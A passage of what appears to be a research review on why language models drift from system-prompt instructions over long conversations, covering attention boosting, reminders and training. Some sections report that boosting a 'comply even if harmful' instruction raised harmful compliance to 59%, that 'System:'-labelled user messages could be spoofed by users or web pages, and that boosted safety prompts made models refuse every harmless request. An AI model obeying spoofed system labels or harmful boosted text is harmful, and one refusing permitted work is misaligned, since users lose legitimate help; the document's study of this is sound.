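In the SpotLight paper, by contrast, SpotLight beat PASTA on nearly every test of formatting and question answering, across seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as word limits, Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction in 42% of prompts without boosting, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. Each paper ranks its own method first overall, on a different set of tasks. An independent comparison that holds side effects equal, as Li and colleagues did using MMLU, would be more useful than either ranking.

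### Results over several rounds

Venkateswaran and Contractor built a longer test from IFEval, with 300 conversations of five rounds each. Five instructions at the beginning applied to every reply. On average, accuracy fell over the conversation by 18.2% without boosting and by 9.3% with SpotLight. The drop shrank most for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, from 22.1% to 6.3%.

They also tried repeating the instructions in every round. Accuracy then fell by only about 5%, although SpotLight without repetition was still more accurate overall, and combining the two helped further. As in Li and colleagues' test, boosting seems to raise compliance throughout the conversation, while repetition is better at preventing the decline.

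*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* reports two tests with a system prompt that asks for answers only in French. In the first, the models wrote a single text of 2,048 tokens in each run. The share of texts entirely in French rose from 31% without a bonus to 94% with the length-dependent bonus at half strength for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the bonus, and a constant bonus with the same average did as well as the length-dependent one.

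In the second test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a story over eight rounds, while the user asked in English for the next chapter. Each setting had 32 conversations.

| Bonus | Share of French late in the conversation | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81–87% (all replies after the first) | 25 of 32 |
| Length-dependent, *s* = 0.1 | 90% (last three replies) | 27 of 32 |
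| Constant, same average | 94% (last three replies) | 27 of 32 |
| Length-dependent, *s* = 0.25 | 96% (last three replies) | 29 of 32 |
| Constant, same average | 94% (last three replies) | 28 of 32 |

Every boost helped a little, but the largest difference in the last column is four conversations. The paper rightly calls these results trends rather than significant effects. It concludes that extra attention to the instruction helps, and that the shape of the bonus makes no clear difference.

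That conclusion may hold only for conversations of this length. For a 20-token prompt and *s* = 0.25, the length-dependent bonus multiplies the prompt's weights by 1.8 after 200 tokens and by 4.5 after 8,000. A constant factor of about 3 or 4 is not far from either value. After a million tokens, the length-dependent factor would be 15, and a constant bonus chosen for short conversations would raise the weights much less.

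An instruction to reply in French is also easy to sustain, because each French reply reinforces it. Neither test shows whether boosting attention to the prompt would preserve a rule that the model needs only once, in the fiftieth round.

*DIAL* (2026) tested a different kind of steering over ten rounds. The method is trained to strengthen a chosen concept in the output. It acts on every token the model writes, so it doesn't rely on attention to a distant prompt. It preserved more of the concept than an instruction given once in the first message, but its effect also weakened over the conversation. When the instruction was restated in every round, combining it with steering worked best. The method was trained only on single replies, and the paper reports that training on long contexts reduces the drift. Even so, the result suggests a boost tuned on single exchanges may weaken for reasons other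 than distance from the prompt.

None of these studies tested attention boosting in a long agent run, where tool output makes up most of the context. The longest conversations with attention boosting had eight rounds, while an agent may make hundreds of tool calls.

### Neglect, refusals and echoes

Raising attention to the prompt reduces attention to other text, often the user's message. In one example from the InstaBoost paper, a model was instructed to express sadness and asked how to define art. With a SpotLight target of 40%, it described its deep sadness and never mentioned art. With InstaBoost, it still gave a relevant answer at *m* = 19, close to the method's highest setting.

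The difference probably comes from heads that normally give the instruction almost no attention. If such a head gives the instruction 0.1% of its attention, InstaBoost with *m* = 19 raises this to 1.9%, while SpotLight with a 40% target raises it to 29%. The model may need some of those heads to read the question. Because a constant multiplier adds little when attention is already low, it is also weak in long contexts, where even the heads that attend most to the instruction may give it very little attention.

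PASTA caused a similar problem in an older model, GPT-J. When Zhang and colleagues increased attention to the instruction to answer in JSON, correctly formatted answers rose from 29% to 92%, but answers with the correct content fell from 25% to 19%, a drop that checking only the format would have missed.

Raising attention to a safety instruction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models a list of forbidden topics and tested them on harmful requests and on harmless ones with similar wording. With an attention target of 10%, SpotLight increased refusals of harmful requests by 6% on average and had little effect on the harmless ones. At higher targets, the models refused more of both. With PASTA, two of the seven models refused every harmless request.

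The mild setting seems to do little harm to general quality. On two formatting benchmarks, a separate model trained to judge replies rated SpotLight's version better 49% to 58% of the time.

Boosting can also make a model talk about its instructions. In the single-text French test, the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In the eight-round test, where replies could end naturally, the extra mentions were mostly in the first reply, and later replies had no more mentions than they did without boosting. Replies also became about 10% shorter.

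A small loss in text prediction is harder to avoid, but it should be smaller when the prompt is relevant to the conversation. In a preliminary run on text that Pythia-160M had generated from the prompt, the half-strength bonus raised perplexity by 1.3%, about half the increase on unrelated human-written text.

Finally, boosting strengthens whatever text the software marks, whether or not the model's developer would approve. In the InstaBoost paper's harmful-request tasks, boosting an instruction to comply even if the answer might be harmful raised compliance from 0% to 59%. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can do the same.

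### Access and speed

To boost attention, an operator needs control over the software that runs the model. Customers of a closed model can't do this through an ordinary interface, although the provider could offer it as a setting. The operator also has to mark which tokens to boost, so Venkateswaran and Contractor had to rewrite the IFEval prompts, which mixed the instructions with the task.

Some of these methods slow the model more than others. Modern software computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights, which saves a lot of time and memory. According to Zeng and colleagues, boosting attention requires storing that table and can make a model up to 2.4 times slower. In the SpotLight paper, the method made replies take 3% to 33% longer and used more memory. But *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes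 InstaBoost's constant bonus as compatible with the fast software. This makes sense because the software can add a fixed number to a logit without knowing any other weight, while split-softmax and SpotLight first need the prompt's current share of attention.

Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the prompt's values instead of its attention weights. Their method, V-Steer, finds attention heads where a conflicting user instruction contributes more to the next token than the system prompt does. In those heads, it enlarges the stored values of the system prompt and shrinks those of the user's instruction. It does this once, before the reply begins, so the model runs at normal speed. On prompts with two conflicting instructions, Llama-3.1-70B followed the system prompt in 5% of cases without V-Steer and 92% with it. The rate was only 32% when the system prompt instead included a sentence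 telling the model always to follow it.

V-Steer also requires identifying which part of the user's message conflicts with the system prompt, and some of its gain may come from weakening that part. Enlarging the values by a fixed factor doesn't prevent dilution, so the prompt's contribution would still shrink as the conversation grows. The prompt attention share in the steered layer wouldn't change, because V-Steer leaves the attention weights there the same.

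In many current models, attention boosting can work in only some of the layers. It can't raise the prompt's share of attention in a sliding-window layer where that share is zero, and a linear attention layer has no attention weights to boost. In Gemma 4 31B, that leaves only the ten full-attention layers. The tests described here used older designs, so it isn't clear whether boosting those few layers would be enough.

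## Repeating the instructions and training models to keep them

Re-injection means repeating the instructions, or adding a reminder of them, later in the context. It only requires adding text, so unlike attention boosting, it also works with closed models. A developer can instead train the model to keep following an instruction given once, many rounds earlier.

### What repetition changes

Re-injecting the instructions adds instruction tokens to the context, so the instructions make up more of the text. It also puts those tokens close to the one the model is generating, which matters for attention heads that favour recent text. Finally, it gives the model a fresh cue, because the repeated instructions come after all the text that the model might otherwise imitate.

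The effect of the added tokens is easy to calculate. Suppose a copy of the instructions with *r* tokens follows every *R* tokens of conversation, and the logits of all copies are higher than those of the other text by *b*. Just before each new copy, the combined share of all copies is

$$\pi=\frac{re^{b}}{re^{b}+R}$$

Repeating the prompt at a fixed interval keeps its share of attention where it was at the end of the first interval, however long the conversation gets. With equal logits, a 200-token prompt repeated every 2,000 tokens keeps a share of 200/2,200, or 9%. After 20,000 tokens of conversation, the ten copies together still have 9%, while a single copy would have only 1%. The nine extra copies add 1,800 tokens, making the context about a tenth longer.

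| Conversation between copies | Share with equal logits | Extra context |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 17% | 20% |
| 2,000 tokens | 9% | 10% |
| 10,000 tokens | 2% | 2% |
| 50,000 tokens | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If all tokens have equal attention logits, the instructions' share of attention equals their share of the text. To keep that share at 9% in a million-token context, an operator has to include about 91,000 tokens of copies of the instructions.

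Repeating the instructions can also help in sliding-window layers, where attention boosting can't reach instructions that have left the window. In a layer with a 2,048-token window, a copy every 2,000 tokens keeps at least part of the instructions inside the window at all times. Each copy leaves a 128-token window after a few sentences.

In some experiments, the software removes each reminder after one reply, so the copies don't accumulate. If all tokens had equal attention logits, one extra copy after 20,000 tokens would raise the instructions' share of attention only from 1% to 2%. If a temporary reminder has a large effect, its position or the fresh cue probably matters more than the added tokens.

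### Why a successful reminder doesn't identify the cause

If a reminder restores compliance, attention decay is only one possible explanation for the original failure. The model may instead have imitated earlier turns in the conversation, or treated the instruction as applying only to the first request. A reminder would help in those cases too.

Comparing the reminder with a placebo, a message of similar form that doesn't contain the instruction, helps separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of an extra message. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *ContextEcho*, a study of 57 real coding sessions. They measured whether models keep their default manner as an assistant after a long session, for example whether they still say they have no favourite programming language. The study therefore doesn't cover rules that an operator has written into a system prompt.

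A single exchange of about 78 tokens brought nearly all of the 23 models close to the top of the scale. It consisted of a reminder that the model is an AI assistant without preferences and an example of a command written with no explanation. The exchange made up roughly 1% of the text in contexts about 30,000 characters long. It also raised compliance with four strict output formats by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with no persona content worked just as well. For the formats, at least, the benefit seems to come from the interruption or the example rather than the reminder's content.

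### Reminders in conversations

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports the largest controlled test of reminders. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four models rated 18 symptoms in the latest messages, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few of the assigned symptoms.

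| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences | When drift is detected | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona prompt | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona prompt | When drift is detected | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction written for the situation | When drift is detected | 18.9 | 87% |

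The two general sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt slowed the drift, even though they repeated none of the persona. They may have led the model to attend more to the original prompt or worked only as a cue. Repeating the whole persona did somewhat better, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately.

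For the tailored corrections, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the initial ones and wrote two to four sentences about the behaviours that had changed. This was by far the most effective method, but the 87% may overstate how well it worked, because the model writing the corrections saw the same ratings that the study used to measure drift. It could therefore steer the student towards doing well on those ratings.

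No reminder took effect until after turn 8. Judging by the fitted rate of decline, the student without reminders had already lost about 8 of the 20 points by then. Each reminder also stayed in the context for only one reply. With fixed timing, scores stayed roughly level over four-turn stretches that contained a reminder and fell by about 5 points over stretches without one, though the 5-point figure includes the steep initial decline. The effect therefore seems to fade soon after the reminder is gone.

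Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Drift No More?*, they argue that drift settles at a stable level by itself and that reminders lower that level. In their main test, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. The researchers compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. Restating the goal in rounds 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of the replies rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

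These results are decent evidence that reminders help, although agreement with GPT-4.1 isn't the same as following instructions. The evidence for a stable level is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fit the change from one round to the next as

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$$

where *D* is the divergence. They take a negative *b* as a sign that something pulls the divergence back towards −*a*/*b*. But *b* would be close to −1 even if the divergence jumped around randomly, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, *b* was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them.

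For the 8-billion-parameter model with reminders, *b* was −2.44, so under the fitted equation a deviation from the supposedly stable level would grow by 44% every round. The estimated level for the larger model rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall. The average divergences in a second table are less than a tenth of those in the paper's main results. A slow decline could also easily go unnoticed in only eight to ten rounds. In the longer ADHD test, scores without reminders were still falling at turn 28.

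The ten-round test in *DIAL* also compares giving an instruction once with repeating it in every message. Two models scored how well Gemma-2-9B expressed the chosen concept, from 0 to 2. When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the score was 1.44 in round 1, 0.64 in round 2 and 0.20 in round 10, almost as low as with no instruction (0.16). When it appeared in every message, the score in round 10 was still 1.27.

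The drop in round 2 is too sudden for attention decay to be a likely explanation. *DIAL*'s concept tests limit replies to 128 tokens, so very little text had accumulated by then. The instruction was also part of the first user message instead of a system prompt, so the model may have applied it only to that request. If so, repeating it would help mainly by making clear that it still applied.

A model can fail to follow an instruction even when the instruction is always in its context. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a method that rebuilds the context for each reply and keeps the standing instruction in it. In the paper's worked example, every reply had to begin with the letter "r". The method succeeded in rounds 1 and 10 but failed in round 4, while the ordinary model failed in rounds 4 and 10. This example is a single conversation, so it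 is weak evidence of how well the method works overall.

### Reminders in agent runs

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second model that chooses what to remind the main agent of during a run, such as a rule, a fact from a tool or an earlier mistake. At every step, this memory agent reads the task, the eight latest messages and its own notes. It updates the notes and then either writes a short reminder for the main agent's next step or adds nothing.

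Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45.9% of 85 command-line tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, compared with 37.6% without it. Its success rate on 278 simulated customer-service conversations rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. In one conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed a regular member. Sonnet 4.5 paid compensation based on the claim when it had no reminders, whereas in the run with the memory agent it was reminded to rely on the records. When Opus 4.6 was also the main agent, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points.

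Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method in the customer-service test. The full method's score differs slightly from its main result.

| Addition to Sonnet 4.5 | Conversations completed successfully |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Notes, with reminders when useful | 61.2% |
| Notes, with a reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| No notes, but a model that can send reminders | 60.8% |
| All notes shown at every step | 58.6% |

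Choosing when to stay silent changed the overall score by only 0.3 points, or one conversation. The paper favors selective reminders because they did better when the three customer-service domains were weighted equally. The notes also added little to the total, though without them the agent did worse on airline tasks and better on telecom tasks. Much of the gain for Sonnet may come from having a stronger model review its recent steps.

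The quality of the reminders also matters. When Wu and colleagues used an untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the memory agent for a larger Qwen model, the average reward on a set of terminal tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After they trained the memory agent, the average reward rose to 0.734.

### Reminders in deployed systems

Developers already use reminders in their products. The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 mentions a long-conversation reminder, which Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message to help the model remember its instructions. Coding agents such as Claude Code also write a task list and update it as they work. The list is mainly for planning, but each update also puts the remaining goals near the end of the context.

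*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes the reminders used in OPENDEV, a coding agent. Its developers found that in long sessions the agent stopped too early, gave up after errors or kept exploring without making progress. An agent might also stop running tests after edits, even though its system prompt told it to run them. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would waste tokens on instructions the agent doesn't currently need, so OPENDEV inserts a short message about one rule just before the decision where the agent would otherwise go wrong.

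The developers attribute these failures to attention drifting away from the system prompt. The success of the reminders is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it, because a message at the moment of decision is also a fresh cue and could help even if attention hadn't drifted. In early experiments, the agent followed reminders noticeably more often when they had the user role than the system role. This is surprising if the system role is supposed to have higher priority, but a recent user message may look more like a request that needs a response.

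Some instructions can stay out of the system prompt until the agent needs them. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@Skills*, propose this for skills, which are files that explain how to do a particular job. Each installed skill normally keeps a description in the system prompt. They measured these descriptions at 50 to 280 tokens each, so a hundred skills would add 5,000 to 28,000 tokens to every request. In their design, the software loads a skill only when the user or the agent names it. This suits procedures better than prohibitions, because an agent about to break a rule may not realise that it should look the rule up.

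Long agent runs also go through compaction, in which the software replaces much of the history with a shorter version. If a 200-token system prompt stays intact while 100,000 tokens of history shrink to 5,000, the share of attention it would get if all tokens had equal logits rises from 0.2% to 3.8%. Compaction should reduce drift if dilution is the main cause and the prompt survives. Across 169 compactions, however, Ding and colleagues found an average change in drift of 0.03 points on a three-point scale, too small to matter by the standard they had set in advance. But they measured drift in the default assistant manner, and mostly used excerpts of about the same length before and after compaction, so this isn't a clean test of dilution.

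Instructions that appear only in the conversation are at greater risk of being lost, as happened to the task description given to Yang and colleagues' coding agent. Re-inserting the task and any standing user instructions after each compaction is an easy precaution.

### How often to remind, and at what cost

Experiments suggest that the content of reminders often matters more than their schedule, although the way attention is spread over a long context favours frequent reminders. In the ADHD study, reminders triggered by detected drift worked no better overall than reminders at fixed times. This may be partly because a trigger can respond only after the model has drifted. Triggering also usually led to more reminders, four or five instead of the three on the fixed schedule. Increasing the fixed schedule from three to five reminders reduced the decline only slightly.

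Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, recommends repeating prohibitions at least every 7 rounds for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. The abstract states that repeating them restores compliance, but Gamage didn't test this. The experiment's three conditions differ only in which tool descriptions they add to the context, and none repeats the rules.

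The recommended intervals are also too long for important instructions, because they mark roughly where compliance with one formatting rule falls below half. Many replies would already break the rule before the first reminder. For Qwen, the 7-round interval matches the condition without extra tools. With 20 additional tool descriptions, only 10% of replies followed the rule by round 5.

Repeating instructions on a fixed schedule is a reasonable starting point for style and persona. For a rule that matters at a specific moment, such as checking a customer's identity before a refund, reminding the agent just before that action makes more sense. If a violation would be serious, the software should check the action directly, because no tested form of reminder eliminated drift.

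Reminders have other drawbacks besides the added text. If the software deletes a reminder after one reply, the provider has to recompute everything after it in the sequence, whereas a permanent reminder leaves the earlier text unchanged. A memory agent adds a call to a second model at every step. Wu and colleagues also saw it present guesses too confidently, repeat information the main agent already had, and raise concerns that led to unnecessary checks.

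Reminders in the user role also carry a security risk. In the ADHD study, the software sent them as user messages that began with "System:". A model that learns to obey such messages might also obey a user who types the same word, or a web page that contains it. Anthropic's interface now allows genuine system messages partway through a conversation, which avoids relying on a label that anyone can copy.

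### Training on distant instructions

Developers can repeat instructions during training so that they do not have to be repeated during use. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023 with a method called Ghost Attention, which, despite its name, does not change the attention computation.

1. Meta took a dialogue and added an instruction to every user message.
2. The latest version of the chat model wrote a reply. With the instruction repeated in the newest message, it was likely to comply.
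3. Meta then deleted the instruction from every user message except the first.
4. The model trained on the shortened dialogue with the reply from step 2 as its target. Meta excluded earlier messages from the training objective, because the model had not written them under the same conditions.

The model thus learned to answer late in a dialogue as if it had just been reminded. Meta's report visualises one dialogue in which the model attended strongly to the opening instruction for longer than it did without the training. The training may have reduced attention decay, though one dialogue can't show that this is why compliance improved. Meta also found that the model kept to an instruction to answer in haiku, which was not in the training data. But Li and colleagues found drift in the released chat model, so the training didn't generalise to all instructions.

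Later work has trained models by rewarding consistency directly. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning over several turns reduced persona inconsistency by more than 55%.

*DIAL* compares two versions of its steering method that share the same architecture. When the method was trained only on single replies, its overall score, which combines the concept with fluency and relevance, fell to 0.75 by round 10. The other version was trained with one to four unrelated earlier turns in front of half of the requests, and its score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Training this version took 12 GPU-hours instead of 4.

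The same long-context training didn't help a second system, which had to read the concept from a line of text at the start of its first reply. It lost the concept in round 2 and scored only 0.12 in round 10. The added turns were unrelated text placed before the request, so they probably never required the model to remember an instruction from an earlier reply, which is the skill Ghost Attention trains. Long training examples therefore also need an early instruction that still determines the correct reply. Some of them should include a user who withdraws the instruction, or the model may learn to keep following it anyway.

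## Whether falling attention explains instruction drift

Boosting attention, repeating instructions and retraining can improve compliance whatever made it fall, so the attention-decay hypothesis needs tests of its own.

The simplest version of the hypothesis is pure dilution. Every later token takes the same amount of attention from the prompt, whatever it says, and compliance depends only on the share that remains. If this were the whole explanation, we would expect the following:

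1. Neutral padding does as much harm as meaningful text of the same length.
2. Compliance declines gradually, because the prompt's share does.
3. All instructions in a prompt fade at about the same rate.
4. Similar models fade at about the same rate.
5. A model that loses its instructions returns to its default behaviour.
6. Restoring the lost attention restores compliance.

The main rival explanation is that the model imitates the earlier conversation, so a conversation full of bullet points leads to more bullet points. If imitation causes drift, the content of the context should matter more than its length.

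### Eight rules in a debugging session

Gamage ran 4,416 trials to test how well 12 models from eight providers follow a set of rules. Each trial was a scripted session about a web application with a failing cache connection. In round 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including the incident ID INC-08453 in every response, and the other five banned something, such as bullet points or the word "however".

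The user requested a long summary of the incident in round 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a script checked the summary against each rule. In any rounds between round 5 and that request, the user only asked the model to continue investigating. Most combinations of model, depth and condition had 30 trials.

In the control condition, the model had three tools. In a second condition, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which raised the average context at round 5 from about 2,600 tokens to 12,600. Gamage also tested two models in a third condition, in which the 20 extra descriptions covered neutral monitoring tools.

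The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed some of the rules.

| Rule | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 13 | Round 16 | Round 20 | Round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident ID | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| No headers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
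| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No bullet points, with 20 cloud tools | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |

All eight rules were in the same short file, so later text should have diluted attention to them about equally. But compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 20%, while the model never left out the incident ID. Gamage concludes that models gradually stop following bans but keep following requirements, yet compliance with most of the bans barely fell. Qwen 3.5 also struggled from the start with one requirement, to end every response with a fixed tag, complying 47% of the time at round 5 and 33% at round 25.

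A better explanation may be that some rules go against stronger habits than others. Models tend to use bullet points in long technical summaries, but they can easily avoid one particular word. The dilution account is consistent with this if the same loss of attention breaks a difficult rule but not an easy one, but then the prompt's share of attention no longer predicts compliance by itself.

The extra tools test the effect of length more directly. They lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban at round 5, but from round 10 onwards compliance averaged 37% with them and 34% without. Ten thousand added tokens therefore lowered compliance much less than twenty more rounds of conversation did.

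The neutral tool descriptions also did less harm than expected if dilution were the only cause. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cloud tools raised the share of trials with at least one broken rule by 12.7 percentage points, and the neutral descriptions reproduced 38% of that increase. In Llama 3.3 70B, they reproduced none of a 7.3-point increase, even though they were longer than the cloud descriptions. But each condition had only about 180 trials per model, so the difference between two failure rates has a standard error of about 5 points. For Gemini, neutral text could account for anywhere from none to all of the increase.

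One of Gamage's results seems to favour dilution. Across the whole dataset, token count predicted failure, but the number of rounds did not after controlling for token count. However, the trials with extra tools also had the most tokens, so the apparent effect of token count may partly come from the content of the tool descriptions.

The models differed widely in how often they broke rules. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at round 5, whereas Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. Nemotron 120B's rate of including the incident ID rose from 37% at round 5 to 100% at round 25 in the control condition. Dilution can't explain this improvement, but imitation can, because each response that contains the ID gives the model another example to copy.

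Gemma's result is especially hard to explain if compliance simply depends on attention share, because the rules eventually fall outside the sliding window in 50 of the model's 60 layers. Gamage suggests that the hosting service may have kept re-inserting the system prompt, but the rules weren't in the system prompt, so this wouldn't have helped.

The study is also limited as evidence about system prompts because its rules came from a file, and models may give less priority to text that a tool returns than to the operator's instructions. Gamage didn't measure attention either, so the study's explanation in terms of attention is a hypothesis.

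Gamage also acknowledges that a model may be imitating its own earlier violations. If it breaks a rule against bullet points in round 10, those bullet points are still in its context in round 16, where it can copy them. Imitation can explain why compliance falls as the conversation gets longer, because each violation adds another example to copy, though Gamage argues that it can't. To separate imitation from falling attention, Gamage proposes giving the model a history in which it has followed every rule, but leaves this for future work.

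### Neutral text and rival text

Retrieval experiments compare the effects of length and content more cleanly. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. Some texts were random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Others were sentences in the same form as the hidden one, including some that gave the river a different code.

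In contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the right code 96% to 100% of the time with neutral text, but only 11% to 21% of the time with rival sentences. Sentences that gave the river a different code caused most of the drop. Across five small models and contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% without such a sentence and 25% to 52% with one or more.

This contradicts pure dilution, but not a broader explanation based on attention. Liu also measured attention to the hidden sentence in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Rival text reduced the sentence's share of attention from 51–77%, depending on the model, to 17–31%. Attention explained 35–58% of the variation in how much the models' performance suffered, while length explained 2–8%. Rival sentences resemble the text these heads attend to, so they take far more attention per token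 than neutral text does.

Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this evidence is correlational. The task also makes a strong correlation likely, because if a head copies codes, attending to the wrong one is almost the same as outputting it. Following a rule about tone or format probably involves many more steps between attention and output.

Neutral text can hurt performance. The safety classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested detected far fewer unsafe passages when Wikipedia text surrounded them. But for a classifier, harmless text is evidence that the input is safe, so it offsets the evidence from the unsafe passage. Whitespace can also lower accuracy. In Liu's tests with MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59% without padding, 58% with neutral text in a context of 4,096 tokens, and 36% with whitespace.

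At shorter lengths, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found that neutral text had little effect on models processing many small items in one prompt. Their success rate stayed about the same when irrelevant sentences raised the average item's length from 136 to 326 tokens.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) makes the strongest claim that length itself does harm. The researchers inserted padding between the evidence and the question, then stopped the model from attending to the padding. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens. Since hidden tokens receive no attention, they can't dilute attention to the evidence, so the loss must have another cause, such as the greater distance between the evidence and the question.

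Liu argues that hiding tokens creates position gaps that were absent from the model's training. In the retrieval task, hidden number padding lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, but the same padding did no harm when it was visible. The loss from hidden padding may therefore be an artefact of the method, and in any case it isn't evidence for dilution.

### Imitation of earlier replies

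Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, studied how a model's own replies affect its later answers. They split maths problems into pieces and revealed the pieces over several rounds, with the model replying after each one. Qwen3-8B solved 90% of the problems when given the original text, 87% when given all the pieces in one message, and only 66% when given the pieces over several rounds.

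The model often guessed before it had all the information, and its guesses stayed in the context. To find out whether these guesses affected the final answer, Lin and colleagues hid the parts of earlier replies that committed to a wrong answer. In 324 of the 537 examples, the model originally gave its earlier wrong answer at least as high a probability as the correct one. Hiding the commitments in these examples shifted the log-probability margin towards the correct answer by 0.861 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4 per token. In the other 213 examples, the shift was only 0.005.

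This masking test shows that the earlier guesses mattered, but not how. Hiding a guess both removes an example to copy and frees attention for the rest of the context.

In a second test, Lin and colleagues kept the user's messages the same but replaced each earlier reply with neutral acknowledgements, such as "Noted", repeated and cut to exactly the same number of tokens. The model's next-token probabilities then moved closer to those it gave when given the complete problem at once. Dilution alone can't explain this, because the number of competing tokens didn't change. A broader account based on attention still could, since a worked answer may draw more attention than a string of acknowledgements.

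Accuracy fell from 90% to 33% when Lin and colleagues gave the model a complete problem followed by a fake earlier reply with a wrong answer. The fake reply was two sentences and a number, far too short to dilute attention to the problem much. But it was worded as a checked calculation, so the model may have trusted it rather than imitated it. The tests also used maths problems, so they don't show how earlier replies would affect a standing rule in a system prompt.

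Similar effects occur in many other models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at reasoning problems. Performance fell by 10% to 20%, and the models' new attempts contained errors similar in structure to those in the failed ones. The effect remained even when a model correctly identified the earlier attempt as wrong, so misplaced trust can't be the only cause.

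A model's initial reliability only partly protects it from the effect of earlier errors in the context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved each problem with and without such errors. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two rates was 0.30 with two earlier errors and about zero with ten. With two errors, the correlation was higher for newer commercial models, at 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

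Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran the kind of experiment that Gamage proposes, but with arithmetic instead of rules. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every round, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen fraction of the earlier answers was wrong.

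Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate in round 100 than in round 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to the history. Larger models lost less accuracy because of length, but were not better at avoiding the effect of errors. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, were not affected by earlier mistakes.

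This is probably the best evidence that both length and imitation matter. But the "length" effect may include anything that changes over a hundred rounds of arithmetic, such as larger totals or more numbers to mix up. Sinha and colleagues didn't measure attention, so dilution is only one possible cause of the loss attributed to length.

### Agents with another goal in their history

Tests of agents that pursue a goal over many steps are closer to how system prompts are used in practice. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, placed models in a simulated investment firm. In the main test of long histories, the system prompt told the agent to minimise its portfolio's emissions, but first to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to return to the emissions goal without being told.

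The researchers measured goal drift with two scores, each ranging from 0 to 1. One measured how much less the agent invested in low-emission stocks than it did in a baseline run, and the other measured how many high-emission stocks it failed to sell. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 steps, or roughly 18,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying low-emission stocks even after 64 steps, or about 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest setting it often failed to sell its high-emission stocks.

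Arike and colleagues then tried to find out why longer profit phases led to more drift.

| Change to the history | Effect on drift |
|---|---|
| One repeated token, same length as the profit phase | Much lower than with the real history, and barely rose with length |
| Random strings in place of the agent's replies and tool use | Rose with the number of replaced replies |
| Empty history, same portfolio | No upward trend with the length of the profit phase |

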